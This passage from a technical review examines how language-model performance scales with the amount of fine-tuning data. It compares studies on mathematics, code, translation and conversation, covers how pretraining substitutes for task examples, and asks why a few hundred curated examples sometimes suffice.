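Other skills follow different curves. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters separately on mathematics, programming and general conversation. For each skill they used five dataset sizes, each four times the last, spanning eight doublings.

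Performance on mathematics kept improving as the training set grew from 430 examples to 110,000. But the full set covered only 7,500 problems, with about 15 solutions for each. A random quarter of the examples would still have included nearly every problem, so the last doublings measured the value of extra solutions more than the value of new problems.

Conversation scores, by contrast, rose sharply between 336 and 1,344 examples, then improved only slowly up to 86,000. Other researchers have found the same with small, carefully chosen datasets.

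Programming scores went up and down irregularly in the two smaller models and rose by roughly equal steps in the largest. Dong and colleagues suggested that the training examples differed in kind from the test problems, and that only the largest model could apply what they had in common. Noise is a simpler possible cause. The test had 164 problems, so a score of 20% has a standard error of about 3 points, which could easily hide a small real gain.

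The curves also changed when Dong and colleagues mixed the three kinds of data. With the smallest datasets, models trained on the mixture generally did better than models trained on one skill alone, but with the largest they did worse. A curve measured on one kind of data may therefore not hold when that data is mixed with other kinds.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, covered a similar range of skills with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. For each skill, they reported that accuracy follows a power law in the amount of data, P = aD^(1/b). Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by a fixed factor, so the gains in accuracy get larger with each doubling. This differs from the power law in which each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining loss.

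For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, the factor per doubling is 1.095. The fitted curve rises from about 35% at 100 examples to 62% at 7,500, and the gain per doubling grows from 3.4 points to 5.4. The formula reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must fail before then. A curve with the same endpoints but an equal gain in points per doubling would never differ from the fitted curve by more than 2 points, which is less than 1.5 times the standard error of the test. The measurements therefore fit OpenAI's doubling rule about as well as they fit the published formula.

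The other tests were too small to show much about the shape of the curve. In programming, the fitted curve for the same model rises from 33% to 40% between 100 and 10,000 training examples, or about 1 point per doubling. That test again had 164 problems. The test of combining two facts had only 100 questions. Its fitted curve gives about 28% accuracy at 1,000 training examples, but a separate comparison in the same paper reports that the model scored 36% with that many examples.

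The quality of the examples changed the slope. On a test of following precise instructions, Llama 3 8B gained about 3 points with each doubling of a dataset full of detailed constraints, and about 1.4 points with each doubling of a general one.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Two studies disagree about which models gain more from additional fine-tuning data, and the disagreement matters for forecasting. Yuan and colleagues found that stronger base models gain less from each doubling of the data, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gain more, with curves that bend upward.

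Both teams fine-tuned Llama 2 models on the GSM8K training problems, so their results can be compared directly. At the full dataset, the fitted curves of Raghavendra and colleagues give accuracies of about 21% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 82% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last doubling of the training data added 2.3 points for the smaller model and 7.8 for the larger. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracies of 41.6% for the smaller model and 63.2% for the larger, and the last doubling added 7.0 and 2.2 points, respectively.

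Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested their models differently. They taught the models to split each problem into smaller questions, used half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and added some randomness to the models' word choices during the test. They also did fewer runs with the 70-billion-parameter model to save computing power, so its curve is less certain.

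Yuan and colleagues' result is better supported on this benchmark because it is based on measured scores for seven models at six dataset sizes. The joint law from Google is consistent with it for loss. But neither shows whether the result holds for harder tasks, where even a strong model starts with a low score and has more room to improve.

### Newer models

All these scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the school problems are too easy to test the rule on much stronger ones. *MathScale* lists GPT-4's score on them as 92.9%, which leaves room for only one more gain of 6 points.

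Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, also measured loss, using a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, to learn how to divide a fixed amount of training data between instructions, mathematics and code. They varied the amount of each type from about 220,000 tokens to 2 million while keeping the other two constant, and fitted a power law to the loss. The exponents were 0.051 for instructions, 0.043 for mathematics and 0.044 for code, so each doubling of one type of data removes about 3% of the reducible loss.

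These exponents are lower than those Zhang and colleagues found for full tuning. Li and colleagues fitted five constants to five dataset sizes spanning only three doublings, which is not enough data to confirm that the curve is a power law. The fits were still useful for choosing the mixture. The mixture chosen from them gave a loss in each domain that was on average only 0.66% above the best the team found by trying many mixtures.

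Developers now also fine-tune models on large public collections of worked reasoning, such as the one in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) extends this work to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It includes curves for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, trained on 316 to 100,000 rows of data.

One of the tests was a 100-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software. The score was 24.3% at 10,000 rows, 26.3% at 31,600 and 39.7% at 100,000. Each doubling of the data added about 1.2 points over the first interval and 8 over the second. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests tasks done by typing commands, the score rose from 7.9% to 10.9% between 31,600 and 100,000 rows, or nearly 2 points per doubling. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports no sign of a plateau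 in this model or in a 32-billion-parameter one.

One would expect growing steps from chained tasks, since a repair counts only if every part of it works. But a score near 30% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the apparent acceleration may be partly chance. The published error bars show the variation between three attempts at the same tasks, but not the variation that comes from which 100 tasks are in the test.

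The choice of data again mattered as much as the amount. When trained on 10,000 rows from another collection, the Nemotron-Terminal-Corpus, the same model scored only 9.3% on the software repairs. With 100,000 rows it scored 34.3%, an average gain of 7.5 points per doubling. At that rate, the Nemotron data would have to double about twice to make up the 15-point lead that the OpenThoughts-Agent data had at 10,000 rows.

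The newer results also show that performance keeps improving with more examples, over ranges of up to eight doublings of the training data. But the gains per doubling are less even than in the 2023 mathematics results, and they are very uneven for software repair.

### Weaknesses the experiments share

Most of these experiments used too few dataset sizes to identify a curve. Yuan and colleagues tested six sizes, Dong and colleagues and Li and colleagues each tested five, and Raghavendra and colleagues tested four or five for most tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested about ten, but these spanned only three to six doublings. Only Lin and colleagues tested many sizes over a wide range, and they measured loss on models that are small and old by current standards.

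The training recipe can matter more than the amount of data. With about 460 problems, LLaMA 2 70B scored 33.6% after 48 passes through the data and 52.8% after three. That 19-point difference is larger than the model's total gain from the next four doublings of the data. Most teams used one recipe throughout, or one for each range of dataset sizes, and a recipe that suits 10,000 examples may be poor for 100. Some of the apparent gain from more data may therefore come from the recipe suiting larger datasets better. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by trying two schedules, but they picked the better one by its test score, which slightly inflates their results.

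Test questions may also have leaked into pretraining. A model that has seen the answers starts with too high a score, and its curve may look flatter than it should. Raghavendra and colleagues checked their mathematics result on GSM1k, a separate set of problems whose answers are not public, and found a similar trend. The software repair tasks are more likely to have leaked, because the original fixes are on the internet.

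The models fine-tuned in these experiments also differ from those that matter most for safety. None had more than 70 billion parameters. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that scaling laws do not always carry over to other kinds of model or other ways of training.

### The results side by side

The table gives gains in loss as a share of the reducible loss and gains in scores in percentage points. The number of doublings is in brackets after each range.

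| Study | Task and model | Range of data | Shape | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | English to German, full tuning | 100,000 to 4.5 million examples (5.5) | Power law in loss | 9.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | English to German, LoRA | 8,000 to 100,000 examples (3.6) | Power law in loss | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Summarisation, full tuning | 100,000 to 900,000 examples (3.2) | Power law in loss | 5.9% |
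| Lin and colleagues | Translation, summarisation and instructions, 30 models | 200 to 1.6 million examples (13) | Slow start, then power law in loss | Grows at first, then depends on the model and task |
| Yuan and colleagues | School mathematics, LLaMA 7B | 925 to 7,400 problems (3) | Roughly logarithmic | 6.0 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | School mathematics, LLaMA 2 70B | 925 to 7,400 problems (3) | Nearly flat | 1.8 points |
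| Dong and colleagues | School mathematics, LLaMA 7B to 33B | 430 to 110,000 solutions (8) | Rising throughout | Varies with model size |
| Dong and colleagues | Programming, LLaMA 33B | 78 to 20,000 examples (8) | Roughly logarithmic | Irregular in smaller models |
| Dong and colleagues | Conversation, LLaMA 7B to 33B | 336 to 86,000 examples (8) | Early jump, then nearly flat | Small after 1,344 examples |
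| Raghavendra and colleagues | School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 100 to 7,500 examples (6.2) | Accuracy as a power of data, close to logarithmic | 3.4 rising to 5.4 points |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Programming, Llama 3 8B | 100 to 10,000 examples (6.6) | Too noisy to tell | About 1 point |
| Li and colleagues | Instructions, mathematics and code, Llama 3.2 3B | 220,000 to 2 million tokens (3.2) | Power law assumed | 2.9% to 3.5% |
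| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | Software repairs, Qwen3-8B | 10,000 to 100,000 rows (3.3) | Rising, with growing steps | 1.2, then 8 points |

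## How pretraining reduces the number of examples needed

LLaMA 2 70B solved more school maths problems after fine-tuning on 925 examples than LLaMA 7B did after 7,400. The 70B model was larger and had learned more during pretraining. Several teams have tried to measure the benefit of pretraining by estimating how much task data it replaces. They found that it replaces a great deal when examples are scarce. Their results differ on how fast this benefit shrinks as examples are added, and on whether performance improves slowly or quickly over the first few hundred examples.

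### The value of pretraining in units of data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much Python training data could be replaced by pretraining on English. They trained models from scratch on Python datasets of different sizes and recorded the loss on held-out code. Then they pretrained a model of the same size on English text, fine-tuned it on a known amount of Python and recorded its loss too. They took the amount of Python that the model trained from scratch needed to reach the same loss and subtracted the amount used in fine-tuning. The difference is the effective data transferred, meaning the amount of task data that pretraining replaced.

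"Scaling Laws for Transfer" describes a pretrained model with 40 million parameters that was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, perhaps 8,000 lines. A model of the same size trained from scratch needed roughly 300 million characters to match its performance, so pretraining reduced the amount of Python needed by a factor of about 1,000.

The pretraining text came to 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and the Python to 22 billion characters from the code-sharing site GitHub. Model sizes and dataset sizes each spanned a factor of about 10,000. The fine-tuning was ordinary next-token prediction on code, with no prompts or model answers. One formula fitted most of the results:

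D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding vocabulary and position embeddings.

For the 40-million-parameter model, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning set. The measured curves for this model show about twice that, so the formula is a rough guide to any single case. With ten times as much Python, the multiple falls to 72, and with a hundred times as much it falls to 11.

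With these two exponents, effective data grows slowly. Doubling the fine-tuning set raises D_T by 13%, and doubling the number of parameters raises it by 30%. To double D_T, a developer would need about 47 times as much Python code or a model about six times as large.

Pretraining makes a model much better at any small dataset size, but each additional example then improves it less. When D_T is far larger than the fine-tuning set, the loss depends almost entirely on D_T, which grows only as the 0.18th power of the number of characters in that set. If the loss of a model trained from scratch has a data exponent of 0.25, the fine-tuned model's exponent is 0.25 × 0.18, or 0.045, so each doubling of the examples removes 3.1% of the reducible loss instead of 15.9%. Hernandez and colleagues wrote down a combined formula of this kind but could not confirm it, because their results for models trained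 from scratch did not follow a simple law closely enough.

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on an even mixture of English and programming languages other than Python. The constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on the fine-tuning data fell from 0.18 to 0.096, while the exponent on model size stayed at 0.38. In the same 40-million-parameter example, this pretraining is equivalent to about 1,800 times the data in the fine-tuning set, but doubling that set raises D_T by only 7%. They interpreted the exponent on the fine-tuning data as a measure of how close the pretraining text is to the task, with a smaller exponent meaning closer. They had expected the other programming languages to help more. Without fine-tuning, adding those languages to the pretraining data multiplied the effective data by only about ten.

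The English pretraining text may have contained some Python, which would make the transfer from English look larger than it was. Before fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English corpus. To test this, the team added that much Python to the pretraining text. If stray Python had explained the whole effect, doubling it should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data rose 4.5 times, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from English.

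The formula holds only when data is scarce, which the team defined as less than a tenth of what a model of that size could use. It is also based on a single kind of transfer, and the smallest fine-tuning set held some 300,000 characters, more than many people have for fine-tuning. For a model the size of GPT-3, the team used the formula to estimate that pretraining on English was worth 370 million characters of Python before any fine-tuning, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply this by 2.8. They called the estimate relatively speculative because it extrapolated 100 times beyond their model sizes and 100,000 times below their smallest datasets.

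### The transfer gap

The Python experiments varied the size of the model but not the amount of pretraining. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, varied the pretraining instead. They pretrained image models on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned them on photographs. Synthetic scenes don't have to be labeled by hand, because the program that generates them can also record what each object is. But they may differ so much from photographs that adding more of them doesn't help.

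Preliminary results and earlier work suggested that a formula for the error should have three properties. With no pretraining, the error follows a power law in the number of photographs. Pretraining on more synthetic images lowers the error until it reaches a plateau. Fine-tuning on more photographs lowers the error whatever the amount of pretraining. The simplest formula with all three properties multiplies a pretraining term by a fine-tuning term. Earlier theories added the two terms, which suits a method that freezes most of the pretrained model, because mistakes from pretraining then survive fine-tuning. If fine-tuning can change every weight, it can also correct those mistakes.

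Mikami and colleagues called the height of the plateau the transfer gap. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time and needs to be right 90% of the time. Enough synthetic images will get it there if the plateau is below 10% error. If the plateau is at 20%, accuracy can't pass 80% however many synthetic images are added, so the developer has to make the scenes more realistic or pay for more photographs.

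Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied the formula to language models at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI:

L = (A p^−α + G) f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, β is the data exponent and E is the irreducible loss. The term A p^−α shrinks as pretraining continues, but the transfer gap G stays the same, so with unlimited pretraining the loss is G f^−β + E. The larger the gap, the more fine-tuning examples are then needed to reach a given loss.

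Barnett took 15 checkpoints of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, from about 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens into pretraining. He fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. One dataset was a fictional encyclopedia of biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote about the inhabitants of a computer-simulated fantasy world, so its facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The others were recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, emails from the energy company Enron, and the genome of a house cat.

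| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Data exponent β | Irreducible loss E | Reducible loss removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 4.0% |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 14.6% |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 10.4% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 8.4% |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 8.2% |

The gap for the encyclopedia is about 15 times the gap for the mathematics papers. With unlimited pretraining, the fitted formula gives the encyclopedia a loss of 2.00 at f = 100, 1.64 at f = 1,000 and 1.37 at f = 10,000. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest dataset had f = 1,100. For the mathematics papers, the losses at the same three sizes are 1.88, 1.87 and 1.85. More examples would steadily improve the model's predictions about the invented world but barely change its predictions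 about mathematics, where pretraining had already brought the loss close to the floor.

That floor is uncertain for the encyclopedia. The 95% interval for E runs from 0.05 to 0.81, and a version of the formula with no irreducible loss predicted held-out results just as well in Barnett's tests. Without a floor, a curve through the first two losses would reach 1.34 at 10,000 instead of 1.37, and the difference would grow with more data.

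The size of a fine-tuning "example" is also unclear. Barnett describes the ten amounts as data points in one place and as tokens in another, and the models handled up to 256 tokens at a time. The largest dataset could have been about two pages of text if the amounts are tokens, or as long as a short book if they are data points. The ambiguity doesn't affect the comparison between datasets, but it makes the formula hard to apply to a real collection of examples.

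The gap, G, measures how much reducible loss is left for fine-tuning. This depends on the task as well as on how much of it pretraining covered, so a small gap is not always a sign of successful transfer. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, which looks nothing like text, but it was the second smallest. He suggested that the genome contains little structure that the model could learn. A string of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason, since a model's loss can't fall any further once it has learned to guess evenly among the ten digits. The Enron emails have a puzzlingly large gap, more than three times that of mathematics papers written after Pythia's pretraining corpus was compiled, even though the emails were in that corpus.

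### Whether the head start shrinks

The two formulas differ on how the benefit of pretraining changes as fine-tuning examples are added. In the formula Barnett took from Mikami and colleagues, pretraining changes the height of the curve but not β. A model with less pretraining therefore needs a fixed multiple of the data to reach the same loss, whether the model with more pretraining has 100 examples or 100,000. In the formula of Hernandez and colleagues, that multiple shrinks as examples are added, from 475 to 72 to 11 in the Python example. Doubling the fine-tuning set doubles its effective size under the first formula and, when data is scarce, increases it by about 13% under the second.

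Results from image models favour the fixed multiple. Mikami and colleagues found that error fell along roughly parallel lines on logarithmic axes for different amounts of pretraining. In *Cliff-Learning*, Wang, Zablotchi and colleagues (2023) also found that image models with every weight fine-tuned eventually improved at the same rate as models trained from scratch, but from a lower error. Hernandez and colleagues' direct comparison of pretrained language models with ones trained from scratch supports the shrinking multiple. Barnett's runs do not settle the matter, because even his earliest checkpoint had trained on half a billion tokens.

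Which formula fits best may depend on how much the pretraining data differs from the task, or on the amount of fine-tuning data, and neither formula should be assumed to hold for a new task without measurements. With a few thousand examples, the choice of formula could change the predicted benefit of doubling the data severalfold.

### A slow start or a cliff

Neither formula describes the slow start that Lin and colleagues found on small datasets. Theirs does, because it includes a "pre-learned data size", D_l, for the task data that pretraining has already supplied:

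L = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

Suppose that D_l is 100 and β is 0.5. At 100 examples, D^β is 10, so the denominator is 110. Doubling the dataset raises the denominator to 114 and removes 3.6% of the reducible loss. At 10,000 examples, D^β equals D_l, at 100, and the next doubling removes 17%. With far more data, D_l hardly matters, and each doubling removes 29%, as in an ordinary power law. New examples make little difference at first because they add little to what the model already knows.

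The smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, shows the bend clearly in English-to-Chinese translation. Going from 200 to 400 examples lowered its loss by 1.4%, from 3.079 to 3.037. Going from 12,800 to 25,600 lowered it by 13.6%, from 2.276 to 1.966. The last doubling, to 1.6 million examples, lowered it by 8.9%.

Some models performed worse after a little fine-tuning than they had before it. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a translation loss of 1.857 before fine-tuning and 2.272 after 200 examples, and it needed about 3,200 examples to get back below its starting loss. A formula in which loss only falls as data increases cannot describe this pattern.

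D_l is hard to take literally as the knowledge a model brings. If the other constants stay the same, a larger D_l makes the slow phase longer, because it takes more examples to outweigh what the model already has. But Lin and colleagues observed that stronger models left the slow phase earlier. The formula can accommodate this because all four constants are fitted separately for each model, but then D_l alone does not show which model knows more. The team also noticed that almost all the models entered the power law once their loss fell below 2.2, close to the level at which new abilities had appeared in another study, but they had no explanation for this. The models also divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable.

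Wang and colleagues coined the term "cliff-learning" for stretches of an image model's learning curve where error falls faster than any power law. They trained a simple classifier on top of CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, to sort small photographs into ten categories. Error fell sharply until the classifier was as accurate as a person, using about a thousandth of the data that a model trained from scratch would have needed. The drop was steeper with better CLIP models.

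Their explanation is that error drops suddenly when a learner's built-in assumptions match the task. Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of five measurements, with unknown weights and no noise. A method that assumes a weighted sum can solve for the weights exactly from five examples, so its error drops to zero at the fifth. A method that copies the answer from the most similar earlier example doesn't assume a weighted sum. Its error falls as a power law, and halving it takes nearly six times as many examples. With 100 measurements, the first method needs 100 examples, while the second would need about 10^15 times as many examples as it already had to halve its error. On this view, pretraining supplies assumptions that happen to suit many later tasks.

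*A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, by Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues at Amazon, gives a third description, intended to predict how many labelled images a developer would have to buy. They found that, on logarithmic axes, error follows a curve when there are only a few images per category and then a straight line as images are added. Their piecewise power law joins the two smoothly. When they fitted it to a handful of images per category and predicted accuracy on larger sets, its predictions were off by 5.8 percentage points on average over 16 classification datasets, compared with 9.2 for a plain power law. In one example, the plain law overestimated the number of images needed by a factor of 12, and the piecewise law by a factor of 1.9.

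All three teams describe a curve that steepens on logarithmic axes. "Slow start" and "cliff" can describe two parts of the same bend, since a curve that begins nearly flat must steepen to reach its normal slope. Wang and colleagues thought this bend did not appear in the Python experiments because even the smallest datasets were too large, and Lin and colleagues gave the same reason.

But the curves could have the same shape for different reasons. The vision studies measured classification error, which, unlike loss, cannot stay worse than guessing for long, so a weak classifier's curve has to start out nearly flat. The piecewise law also fits some models with no pretraining, so pretraining cannot fully explain the bend. Even in vision, the cliff doesn't always appear. The method that produced one on photographs came much closer to an ordinary power law when the task was to read house numbers.

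The language results do not clearly show the steeper fall that Wang and colleagues found in better base models. On a mixture of instruction tasks, increasing the training data from 200 to 6,400 examples lowered the loss of the smallest GPT-2 model by 12.8% and that of the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, by 12.6%. The largest model started with a lower loss.

Loss may have dropped abruptly somewhere below the smallest dataset size tested. In summarisation, the first 200 examples lowered the smallest GPT-2's loss from 4.147 to 2.691, more than the next 13 doublings of the data combined. Lin and colleagues tested nothing between zero and 200 examples, so it is unknown whether the loss fell abruptly or gradually over that range.

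### When more pretraining does not help

With enough task data, pretraining stops helping and can hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Fine-tuned models of that size never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they could use. The researchers called this ossification because pretraining seemed to leave the weights unable to adapt. The team did not try hard to find training settings that would prevent it, and thought larger models might behave differently.

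A larger model fine-tuned on translation also benefited less from pretraining as the fine-tuning set grew. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages and fine-tuned copies of it to translate from English. When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, more of it steadily improved the translations, especially when there were few translated sentences to fine-tune on. With the largest fine-tuning sets, which ranged from 312 million tokens for Romanian to 21 billion for French, the amount of pretraining hardly mattered, and models with no pretraining did almost as well.

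They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short runs of words it shares with a human translator's version. When they pretrained on English alone and fine-tuned on up to 210 million tokens of English-to-French data, the BLEU score improved at first and then got worse as pretraining went on. The loss on the same French translations kept falling, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have continued pretraining even as it made the translations worse. The same thing happened with pretraining on German alone or Romanian alone, but not with pretraining on French alone.

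Isik and colleagues attributed the divergence between loss and usefulness to a poor match between the pretraining text and the task. They scored the match by each language's share of the text, but that score does not predict the divergence well. Translation into German kept improving even when the pretraining text was all French or all Romanian, with a match score of zero. Their study is better evidence that loss and usefulness can diverge than of when they will.

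### What a better base model changes

Improving the base model can substitute for a great many fine-tuning examples. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula, making the model ten times as large multiplies the effective data by 2.4. Getting the same increase from fine-tuning data alone would take about 130 times as much of it.

The transfer gap determines how much additional pretraining can help. By the end of Pythia's pretraining, Barnett's pretraining term for the mathematics papers had fallen to 0.040, compared with a gap of 0.166. Unlimited pretraining would remove that term, lowering the loss as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by about 40. For the encyclopedia, the term was 0.049 and the gap 2.570, so unlimited pretraining would help only as much as 17% more fine-tuning examples. The encyclopedia's biographies describe people a program invented, so general text written beforehand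 can't contain them.

The figure of 40 is very rough, because small errors in β or G change it greatly, and the 95% interval for the mathematics gap extends to zero. Both figures assume that the model stays the same size and trains on more of the same kind of text. A larger model or better-chosen text might shrink the gap itself. Barnett thought it plausible that larger models have smaller gaps but did not test it. He also warned against applying his constants to models much larger than 2.8 billion parameters.

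In tests by Lin and colleagues, a stronger base model needed about a thousandth as many summarisation examples to reach the same loss. Meta's OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters had a loss of 1.694 after 200 examples, while the smallest GPT-2 needed about 200,000 to do as well. Their losses can be compared directly because the two models divide text into tokens in almost the same way. OPT gained less than GPT-2 from each further doubling of the data, but it was still ahead at 1.6 million examples, with a loss of 1.245 compared with 1.431.

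On translation, OPT began with a similar advantage, and GPT-2 needed about 25,600 examples to beat the loss OPT reached with 200. But OPT then improved so slowly that its loss at 1.6 million examples was 1.738, compared with 0.929 for GPT-2, a much smaller model. This could be due to ossification or to a training recipe that suited OPT badly.

A doubling curve therefore applies only to the base model it was measured on. The smallest GPT-2's curve for summarisation correctly shows that the model needs about 200,000 examples to reach a loss of 1.69, but you couldn't predict from it that another model would reach the same loss with 200.

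## Why a few hundred examples sometimes suffice

A model may need very few examples if it already has an ability and only has to learn when to use it. Getting a model to use an ability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one, is called elicitation. If fine-tuning mostly elicits, performance should rise steeply over the first few hundred examples and then flatten, because once the model has learned what the user wants, more examples of the same kind add little. A formula that assumes the same gain from each doubling of the data would fit neither part of this curve.

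A model that has only been pretrained often has abilities it doesn't show. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. Fine-tuning on questions followed by answers makes the model more likely to continue with an answer, without teaching it any geography.

### A thousand examples for a chatbot

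*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a strong base model into an assistant.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. The researchers took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, called LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%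 of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

In a separate test of dataset size, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasingly large samples from Stack Exchange and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. Using sixteen times as much data didn't visibly improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point.

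A few examples of the right kind had a large effect. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

### Competition mathematics

Conversation is an easy test of the hypothesis because so much of it is style. In 2025, two teams tried the same approach on competition mathematics, starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Their main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high school students, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999.

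In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded the questions that Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 hard ones. They paired each with a solution that explained and checked its steps, drawing on human experts and stronger models such as DeepSeek's R1.

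| Study | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Chosen questions | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | All questions | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Chosen problems | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
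| Ye and colleagues | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 easier competition problems. The untrained model's AIME score probably differs between the teams because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts with some randomness, while Muennighoff and colleagues took one attempt without any. With 30 problems and one attempt, each problem is worth 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the advantage of 59,000 examples over 1,000 runs from −13 to +20 points, so the larger dataset could still be much better or much worse.

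Larger datasets brought further gains. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model of the same size on 800,000 examples and reached 72.6% on the same exam. The 1,000 examples in *s1* had added 23 points, and the next 799,000 would account for about 23 more, or 2.3 points per doubling of the data. DeepSeek's examples came from a stronger model, which may explain some of the further gain. The comparison fits a curve that rises steeply and then much more slowly, but doesn't go flat.

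Muennighoff and colleagues also raised their model's score from 50.0% to 56.7% without any more training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their program inserted the word "Wait" instead, which often led the model to check its work and correct mistakes. The word "Wait" contains no mathematical knowledge, so the model must already have been able to solve those extra problems.

### What the models had already seen

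Both teams credited pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesized that the model had been exposed to large amounts of reasoning in its trillions of pretraining tokens, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) says more firmly that the result reveals that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights.

If the model had already seen many worked solutions of this kind, 817 is the number of examples it needed on top of those, not the number needed to learn competition mathematics from scratch. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been through a round of instruction training before either team received it. Building the small datasets also took a lot of work, since someone first had to collect tens of thousands or millions of problems and run stronger models on them.

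Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. The older model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer one, but its pretraining data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. This is the best evidence in either study that the effect of the examples depends on what the base model learned in pretraining. Ye and colleagues did not report the older model's scores before fine-tuning, so we don't know how much it improved.

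The newer model may have seen the test problems themselves, which would be more damaging. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's GitHub page, reports a score of 44.6% on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's release. That is lower than on the 2024 exam, but far too high for memorised answers to be the whole explanation. The model also improved on kinds of problems that were absent from its training set, rising from 56.7% to 76.2% on primary school problems in Chinese and from 48.0% to 66.7% on graduate-level science questions.

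### Reasoning improves after style has settled

The strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis implies that a small number of examples is enough for any task, because the model has only format left to learn. Raghavendra and colleagues found evidence against this, since accuracy in their experiments kept rising over thousands of examples. Their analysis of the mistakes that Llama 3 models made on school mathematics and on questions that require combining two facts also counts against it.

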